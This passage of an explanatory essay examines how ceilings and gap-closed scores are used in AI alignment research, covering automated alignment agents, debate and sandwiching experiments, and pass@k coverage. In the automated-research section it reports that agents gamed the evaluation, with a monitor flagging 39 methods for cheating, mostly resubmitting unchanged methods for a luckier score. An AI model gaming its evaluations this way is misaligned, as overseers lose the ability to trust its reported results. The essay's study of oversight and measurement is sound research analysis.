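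NeuronFeed's headline reported the figure as a 97% "success rate", which suggests that 97 of every 100 attempts worked. Jengar (2026) wrote that Claude did alignment research at "roughly four times the effectiveness of human researchers", apparently by dividing 0.97 by 0.23. The ceiling cancels out of that division, so a badly trained ceiling model would not affect the result. The result is the ratio of two gains over the weak supervisor, one from two people tuning four existing methods and the other from the best result of a large automated search. That ratio is weak evidence of how effective either would be on another problem.

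### A perfect score as the ceiling

The second project used a perfect score as the ceiling instead of a trained model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They could use any training method that took no more than about 30 minutes on one processor, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data.

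For each failure, three to five benchmarks supplied the score. The share of the headroom closed on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the agents' training. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying the *n* shares together and taking the *n*th root. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. Three benchmarks at 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. This stops an agent from winning by improving only the easy benchmarks.

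| Failure | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

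Here, reward hacking means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. Prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing, and sycophancy means going along with a user's mistaken belief. The Four Signals headline *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) presents all ten results as the same kind of success, although the agents closed only about a quarter of the gap for sycophancy.

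That 26% depends partly on the use of a geometric mean. The winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33.3% on ELEPHANT. For the overall figure to be 26.4%, it must have closed about 8% on the third benchmark. An ordinary average would have been about 36%.

### Can the ten results be compared?

A perfect score has one clear advantage over a trained ceiling, which is that no method can exceed it. But it may be out of reach. If *M* is the attainable maximum on a benchmark and *B* the baseline, the reported share is the share of the attainable improvement that the method achieved, multiplied by

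$$\frac{M - B}{1 - B}.$$

This multiplier is at most 1, so a perfect-score ceiling makes methods look less successful than they are, by an amount that depends on the baseline. The table gives the largest share of the gap that any method could close if wrong labels or scoring errors cap the benchmark at 95% or 90%.

| Baseline | Benchmark capped at 95% | Benchmark capped at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 86% |
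| 60% | 88% | 75% |
| 85% | 67% | 33% |

The team accepted benchmarks with baselines between 5% and 90%, so a modest number of wrong labels could barely affect the gap on one benchmark and make up most of it on another. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, wrong labels in one benchmark can lower the score for the whole group. If a flawless model can close 100%, 100% and 33% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is 69%.

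Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct, that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the test, that the benchmark differed from others in its group, and that it ran fast enough. This is a sensible way to reject a badly broken benchmark, but it can't establish that the maximum score is 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, there is a 28% chance that 25 random examples will contain no errors, and even at 10% the chance is 7%. The larger audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam found mistakes in the answer keys of both.

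Scoring errors also vary, since some of the benchmarks use fixed rules and others rely on a language model's judgement. On RAGTruth, one of the hallucination benchmarks, a trained detector checks whether a response contains claims that its source does not support. The Llama model's baseline there was 57.7%, so if the detector wrongly flagged one in ten faithful responses, a model that never invented anything would close only 76% of the gap. With a lenient detector, a model could score 100% while still inventing claims.

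A perfect score is an odd target for some benchmarks. One of the tests for concealing uncertainty measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On a limited number of questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show a small mismatch by chance. Limited ability can also keep a model from a perfect score. However honest its training has made it, a model with three billion parameters may miss a contradiction between a summary and its source because the task is too hard for it.

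The ten rows also cover five different models, because the team picked the candidate with the most room to improve on each failure. Reward hacking and sycophancy share a model, but results for one small model on two different sets of benchmarks don't show that reward hacking is nearly solved or that sycophancy is the hardest problem. The rows are much better evidence that, for each failure, the agents found training that raised all the chosen benchmarks.

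The headline percentages also leave out losses in capability. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so a method could pass despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that closed 96% of the reward-hacking gap lost ten points on school-level mathematics. Anthropic's August announcement said that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says only that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and it drops the word "reliably" from the title.

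### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues warn that each headline result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore too high. If 150 equally good methods each had an independent standard error of three points, the best would on average look about eight points better than it is. The agents seem to have noticed that they could exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

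Selection also affects the comparison with people, because the agents' average includes only their winning methods. The team paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a score. On deception, six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' winning methods averaged 85% over several runs. The team does not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggests that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

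### Held-out tests, audits and larger models

The August project added several checks that the April one lacked. For each failure, the team hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some hidden tests were closer to the originals than others. The power-seeking test used new games from the same benchmark, while the hallucination test used a different dataset.

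One hidden test may not be enough to show that a method generalises. In an experiment on prompt injection, agents optimised for a single benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden test for this failure, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

The team then used Petri as the final test, because the hidden benchmark had helped to choose which leading method to audit. In Petri, one language model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a production model.

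The audits give a second way to measure the gap, and their results can disagree with the benchmarks. Deception and prompt injection have nearly equal benchmark results in the main table, with 82% and 79% of the gap closed, but very different results in the audits. In conversations of three turns, the winning deception method lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the distance to a rating of 1. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the distance.

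Higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing much improvement in the audit. The deception method from the middle of the ranking had an audit rating of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for the winner, and the ratings for prompt injection were 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no more useful information, that the small models may be near their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly for the experiment to detect. They audited four methods for each of the two failures, which was too few to tell which explanation was right. Luck in selecting the winner could also contribute, since it raises the winner's benchmark score without changing its behaviour.

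They describe all these tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They studied only ten well-known failures and did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### The remaining 28% for Claude Opus 4.8

In the project's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early model's score on the Petri audit and a perfect score. The released Claude Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

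The agent's PGR would be 65/72, or 0.90, with the released model as the ceiling. That supports Anthropic's description of the result as nearly matching its production models, at least on this audit. If the ceiling is a perfect score, more than a third of the gap is still open. Both calculations are correct, but the released model, like the Qwen student in April, has not been proven to be a maximum.

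Even the seven-point difference is hard to interpret. For audits that cover ten kinds of behaviour at once, the team used a modified score. If *k* of the ten improve, and $c_i$ is the share of the gap closed on each of those, the score is

$$\frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}.$$

A model that closes 72% of the gap on all ten scores 72%, while one that closes 72% on nine and makes no progress on the tenth scores 65%. Slightly weaker results on all ten could produce the same seven-point drop. The agent's version was also the best of more than 50 on this audit, while the released model came from a training process with many other aims, so the true difference may be somewhat larger.

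The 28% that the released model left open is a share of the distance between the early version's average rating and a rating of 1, not the share of conversations in which the model misbehaves. If the early version averaged 3 on each kind of behaviour, closing 72% of that distance would leave a rating of about 1.6. Some of the remainder is presumably real misbehaviour that better training could remove, and some may come from the judge, which can rate a harmless conversation above 1.

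Closing another part of the gap may require making the model less useful. The team ran similar ten-part searches on two open models and rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted version closed 21.6% of the gap, while a version that refused too much closed 48.0%. Perhaps only a model that people would not want to use can get a perfect safety score, in which case the maximum for a helpful model is below 100%. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to read the conversations that still receive poor ratings and decide which of them show a real fault.

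Anthropic also called the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, based on the amount of training data each used. That figure doesn't account for the difference between 65% and 72%, or for any benefits of the production procedure in behaviour that the audit didn't measure, such as political bias.

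## Judges with full information as the ceiling for debate

Most of the ceilings so far came from better labels, true rewards or perfect scores, but in debate experiments the reference system gets more information instead. Two experts who have read a text argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the text picks one. The floor is the judge's score without help, and the ceiling is the score of a judge or other reader who has the text. The gap between the two shows how much having the text helps. Researchers study debate mainly for a different problem, where the judge has all the relevant material but can't follow it.

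### Sandwiching

These experiments are a form of sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts supply the upper bound. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a working experiment. It is called sandwiching because the model is more capable at the chosen task than a typical person but less capable than an expert. The experts only check the results at the end. A technique that passes this test might also work on tasks for which no expert exists.

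For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys and took the expert scores from other papers. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. They had five minutes for each story question, although reading a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes. In the assisted condition, they could chat with a language model that had the story.

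| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert figure | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On QuALITY, a person assisted by the model recovered 63% of the gap between the unaided score and the expert score. But the expert score comes from a majority vote of three readers. When majority votes are used for the assisted score too, with an unaided floor of 50.0%, the share recovered is 83%. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is weaker still, because it was a guess about how a committee of experts would score.

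The team also had to keep the floor, the participants' unaided score, low. They hired five people for each task and dropped one from each group for doing too well alone. The person they dropped from QuALITY scored 89% unaided, apparently by reading very fast. The decision makes sense because sandwiching needs participants who can't do the task alone, but including this person would have raised the floor from about 49% to 57%. Everyone had the same story and the same five minutes, so much of the gap between this person and the others probably came from reading speed.

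### How QuALITY's questions were chosen

Most of the debate experiments use QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether models can understand long texts. Writers read a whole text, wrote ten questions about it with four options each, and earned bonuses for hard ones. Five annotators tried each question with 40 seconds to look at the text, and three or five others answered it with no time limit. The official answer is the majority choice of the untimed annotators and the writer. The team dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most untimed annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 out of 7,620. About half of these count as "hard", meaning most of the timed annotators got them wrong.

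To estimate human accuracy, three new annotators answered 367 of the questions. Their majority vote matched the official answer 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on hard questions. Later papers used both numbers as ceilings.

Neither number is the best a reader could do. Pang and colleagues estimate that untimed annotators spent 50 to 60 minutes reading a text and answering 20 questions, along with three follow-up questions on each. After the reading, that leaves less than three minutes per question. A person who spent an afternoon on one question would probably do better.

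Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) filtered the questions further in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept a question only if every untimed annotator had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the time-limited annotators had answered it correctly. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges were unlikely to know the plots. They also cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

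These filters determine much of the gap before any debate takes place. The original untimed annotators score 100% on the remaining questions by construction, and a judge without the story has little to go on. Filtering makes sense because ambiguous questions would only add noise. But it limits the results to questions that the text clearly settles and excludes disputed ones, where a judge may need the most help.

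### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In early experiments on QuALITY, one or two rounds of debate between people did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with skilled debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes from the story. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate, with a small penalty for each extra round.

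For comparison, the team introduced consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the human experts did and often repeated quotes it had already used.

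The floor was about 50%. Each question had two options, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%. The ceiling, 92.5%, was an estimate of how often the answer key is right, not a score that any reader achieved. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and they called it arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. Counting the arguable cases as half right gives roughly 92.5%. This ceiling is closer to an attainable maximum than to the score of a reference judge. Debate recovered 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

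Michael and colleagues note that the real limit may be higher than 92.5%, because a participant can guess which answer the question writer had in mind even when that answer is wrong. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. If 92.5% were a hard limit on every debate, this would happen about 6% of the time. But they were the best of many judges, so some luck is expected.

### One debate result with three ceilings

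Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on a larger scale. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. After three rounds, a judge read the transcript and chose an answer. The judge was either a language model or one of 21 people.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No text and no help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
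| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the text | 92.5% | 89%, borrowed from QuALITY |

The model's ceiling was measured directly, by having GPT-4-Turbo answer the questions with access to the story. The team never gave people the text, so it used the human score on QuALITY's hard questions as the human ceiling. That score came from votes rather than individual answers, on questions with four options, including many that the team's filters would have removed. The team expected it to be a lower bound on what human experts could score. The differences mostly support this, because questions are easier when they have two options or when all earlier readers agreed on the answer.

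Debate added 28 points for both kinds of judge. The share of the gap recovered depends on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Score | Share recovered, GPT-4-Turbo | Share recovered, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers with the text | 89% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with the text | 92.5% | 63% | 86% |
| Perfect score | 100% | 54% | 70% |

The human judges scored 12 points below a perfect score but only one point below the human ceiling of 89%, so a reader who used that ceiling would conclude that debate had almost solved the problem. The human test had only 47 questions, so the difference between the 89% and 92.5% ceilings amounts to fewer than two questions.

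The paper gives evidence that both lower ceilings are too low. When the team combined the verdicts of up to six human judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate rose to between 95% and 98%. These judges had seen only short quotes from the stories, yet they scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo did with the whole text. The team also read the transcripts of debates that people had judged wrongly and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly. Better debaters might therefore help even a single judge.

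### How much of the gain comes from quotes

In both experiments, software checked quotes against the story, and judges could see which were genuine. Each verified quote gives the judge a piece of the missing text, so a long enough debate would reveal the whole story, and the judge would reach the ceiling by reading it. Michael and colleagues added their penalty for extra rounds partly for this reason.

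Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotes by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the quotes, only the arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to be persuasive. The team kept arguments in their main experiment because human readers find them more natural. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

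Debate still adds something. In the experiments with human experts, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges did ten points worse with consultants, so the amount of text revealed cannot explain the difference. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the passage that a dishonest expert would leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

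The share of the gap that debate recovers on QuALITY mostly measures how well a few chosen quotes can replace a whole story. This is useful for questions about large bodies of documents, but much less informative about a long mathematical argument, where the judge can already see every line and a quote adds nothing.

### Tasks with no hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate both when the judge had less information than the debaters and when it had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. On three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could see an article. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them came from differences in knowledge or reasoning.

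When the judge couldn't see the article, the results resembled the earlier ones. Debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers, except with Gemma 7B, which did no better after a debate than alone. Every judge, even a weak model, did best when it could read the article itself instead of relying on other models' arguments about it.

Without a hidden article, most of the benefit over unaided answers disappeared. On the five text-only tasks:

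- GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse after a debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

The team considers GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to judge, and concludes that debate gave them a small benefit or none. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had similarly found that debates between GPT-4 models on tasks such as MMLU did not improve the accuracy of Claude 2, a weaker judge.

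Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks. But Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who saw only that comparison could miss that the judge would have done about as well with no help.

The team also read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A ceiling based on access to a text cannot capture this kind of failure, because the judge already had all the information it needed.

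Tasks with no hidden article have no obvious ceiling, because there is nothing left to show the judge. One candidate is the debaters' own accuracy, which was 84% on the text-only tasks of this kind. This is roughly the accuracy a judge could reach by adopting everything the debaters know, though a judge might exceed it by noticing from a weak argument that the debaters' preferred answer is wrong. The other candidate is 100%, which includes questions that neither the debaters nor the judge can answer.

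### Why researchers hide the text

Khan and colleagues defend the information gap on practical grounds. A judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge, in which case researchers learn little about debate. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters. It also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, whereas a skill gap requires a weaker model, which any long argument may confuse.

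The best argument for the design is that researchers can add or remove an information gap while keeping the judge fixed. GPT-4-Turbo has the same biases and reasoning ability with or without the story, so access to the story is the only cause of the gap between its two scores. Researchers can't temporarily give a weak model the reasoning ability of a stronger one, so to get a ceiling for a skill gap they have to use a different judge, who will differ from the first in many other ways. They can also withhold tools or time and later restore them, but those are forms of access too.

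This argument supports the GPT-4-Turbo ceiling much better than the human one, which came from different readers answering different questions. Researchers could fix that by letting the human judges read the story after giving their verdict and then answer again. This would take far more of the judges' time, but it would measure the human ceiling with the same people and questions.

Comparing judges with and without the story measures an information gap cleanly, but lacking the story is different from lacking a skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasion, and Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally include several kinds of gap.

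### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly moved away from hidden texts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and debate adds only a critic's argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the gap between the judge and the experts by how accurately each answers alone. This definition works for any task with an answer key, and it makes the better expert's unaided score a natural reference point. However, it doesn't show whether the judge lacks facts or reasoning ability, since either can lower a score.

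A stronger judge can also serve as the reference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge and used its verdicts to train the debating models. Letting the first debater reply to the second made up for much of the judge's weakness, with nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

Other researchers have studied judges who start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and the benefit was larger for those with mainstream views.

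In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The team arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. In a separate analysis that combined people's verdicts by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

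The study has no informed judge to serve as a ceiling. With a perfect score as the ceiling, debate with a single human judge recovered 28% of the gap above the floor of 41.3%. But that floor is below the 50% that guessing would earn, because the team deliberately included so many people with false beliefs. Part of the improvement therefore only brought judges up to chance, and measured from 50%, debate recovered 15% of the gap.

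Prompts had an even stronger effect on the floor for AI judges. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time with no belief in its prompt, 91.4% with a correct general belief and 13.1% with a false one. Debate widened the gap between the correct and false beliefs, raising accuracy to 93.4% with the correct belief and lowering it to 8.1% with the false one.

With no belief in the prompt, results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 3 Flash already scored 92.9% before the debate, so it could gain at most about seven points. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge can. A strong judge may therefore gain little from a debate because the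 debaters know little that it doesn't. We can't tell from its score alone whether that is the reason or whether it failed to follow their arguments.

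## Perfect selection from many samples

When a language model samples hundreds of answers to a problem, a selector has to find a correct one among them. Its score can't exceed coverage, or pass@k, which is the score of a selector that always picks a correct answer when the *k* samples include one. Researchers often treat the gap between coverage and an ordinary selector's score as the gain they could get from a better reward model or verifier (a program or model that accepts or rejects answers). But some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, and coverage keeps rising with *k* even if no real selector improves.

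### Estimating coverage

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample *k* answers to each problem and count the problems with a correct one. *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, points out that this gives very variable results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most papers now use. The experimenter samples *n* answers to a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones:

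$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* that are all wrong. The fraction is the probability that *k* randomly chosen answers are all wrong, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one is correct. The benchmark's score is the average of this probability over all problems.

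Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 0.53. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, gives 0.49. It is too low on average because it allows the same wrong answer to be drawn more than once.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows as a model makes more attempts at each problem, up to 10,000. For mathematics, they compared coverage with three ordinary selectors: the most common answer, the answer a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

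| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| The ordinary selector that improved most | 40.50% | 41.41% |

The gap grew from 42 points to 57, even though the selector improved slightly. Majority voting could hardly have kept up with perfect selection, because a correct answer that appears a few times in 10,000 samples doesn't change which answer is most common. With a reward model, results can decline as samples are added, because of the overoptimisation seen in the gold-model experiments.

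Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K's school-level problems to see whether it was valid, and so something a better verifier could detect. More than 90% of it was, even on problems the model rarely solved. This is good evidence that a better verifier could have closed much of the gap on GSM8K. It is less clear for MATH, where Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from solving 0.27% of problems with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a large part of that 57% probably came from lucky guesses.

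On some tasks a program can do the selecting. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so it can turn coverage directly into solved problems. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output, can select code in the same way. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system had fixed 43%. But the benchmark supplies the tests that confirm a fix, and a developer with a new bug often has no such test.

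The tests and answer keys also contained errors. On 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same code. On 35 of 122 programming problems from CodeContests, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. The answer key was wrong for the only GSM8K problem on which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched it in 10,000 attempts.

### Coverage from guessing

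Multiple-choice questions show most clearly how coverage can rise without any ability. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. With ten guesses, its coverage is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

A majority vote over the ten guesses still scores 25%, which is 69 points below perfect selection. This gap doesn't measure what the model can do, because a verifier could close it only by already knowing the answers, and such a verifier could pick from the four options without seeing any samples.

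Questions with open answers are harder to guess, but drawing many samples partly offsets this. Answers to AIME, a competition used in many of these experiments, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would cover 23% of the problems with 256 samples and 64% with 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, so these figures don't estimate how much of their coverage is luck, but they show that luck can matter at the sample counts researchers use.

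### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Now suppose that a system draws answers until a verifier accepts one, and returns that answer. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that the returned answer is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

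If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, coverage at 100 samples (the chance that at least one is correct) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, the returned answer is correct 0.05/0.145 of the time, or about 34%. Drawing a million samples would not change that figure, because each draw is nearly twice as likely to produce an accepted wrong answer (9.5%) as an accepted correct one (5%).

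The table gives the same calculation for other verifiers and models, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

In this example, a better verifier could close the gap, but it would have to be extremely accurate. A weaker model would need an even more accurate verifier.

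Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. On a task to return the positive numbers in a list, a model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

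Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Some wrote them so often that, even with unlimited attempts, they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with particularly poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. If the original tests had both selected and scored the programs, every false positive would have counted as a success, and the limit would have been invisible. Coverage measured with weak tests has the same flaw.

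Stroebl and colleagues also explain why later samples can be worse than earlier ones. Their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval treats 58% of tasks as easy and the rest as hard. A program is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, accuracy rises from 56% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts, while coverage approaches 100%.

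If the tests reject the first two programs, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard. The third program then has a 15% chance of being correct and a 21% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, so the system should stop after two attempts if a hidden bug does as much harm as a working program does good. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When bugs did less harm, the best number was higher for some models because their false positive rate rose more slowly.

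### How much of the gap a real selector closes

In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared a perfect selector with real ones on 10,198 multiple-choice questions modelled on two professional finance qualifications. GPT-4o answered each question three times by writing a short program, once without help and once with each of two methods that look up financial formulas. The selectors chose among these three answers.

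| Selection on all questions | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the unaided answer | 69.37% | – |
| Always use the first lookup method | 68.09% | −1.27 |
| Always use the second lookup method | 68.06% | −1.30 |
| Verifier chooses between the two lookup methods | 68.92% | −0.45 |
| Perfect selector | 76.83% | +7.46 |

The verifier was a language model that saw both programs and their results. It reduced overall accuracy, so it closed none of the gap. It could not have closed the whole gap, because only the perfect selector could return the unaided answer. When both lookup methods gave the same wrong answer, the verifier could not return a correct one.

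Lin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, which they call a gate, to decide from the question and the unaided attempt whether to use the second lookup method. On 5,088 held-out questions, the gate raised accuracy from 70.83% to 71.23%, correcting 55 answers and making 35 correct ones wrong (p = 0.045). The second method corrected about 5% of answers over the full set of questions, so a perfect gate would have gained about five points. The trained gate gained 0.39 points, or roughly 8% of that.

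The paper is unusually careful to label the perfect selector's 76.83% as a ceiling, not a score that a user could get. It describes the selector as "post hoc, gold-using, and nondeployable" and separates it from the real methods in the results table. The team computed the selector's score only after all the answers were final. The gate never used the selector, and the team fixed the gate's settings before testing it on the held-out questions.

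Even when clearly labelled, the 7.46-point gain may not show that the methods complement one another, as Lin and colleagues conclude. GPT-4o's unaided answer was wrong on 30.6% of the questions. Each question has three or four options, so a random guess would be right on between a quarter and a third of the questions GPT-4o missed. A perfect selector choosing between the unaided answer and one random guess would therefore gain between 7.7 and 10.2 points, more than it gained from the two lookup methods together. As with the combined ceiling of Goel and colleagues, a perfect selector can raise the score using answers that contain no knowledge.

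### Does pass@k limit what reinforcement learning can add?

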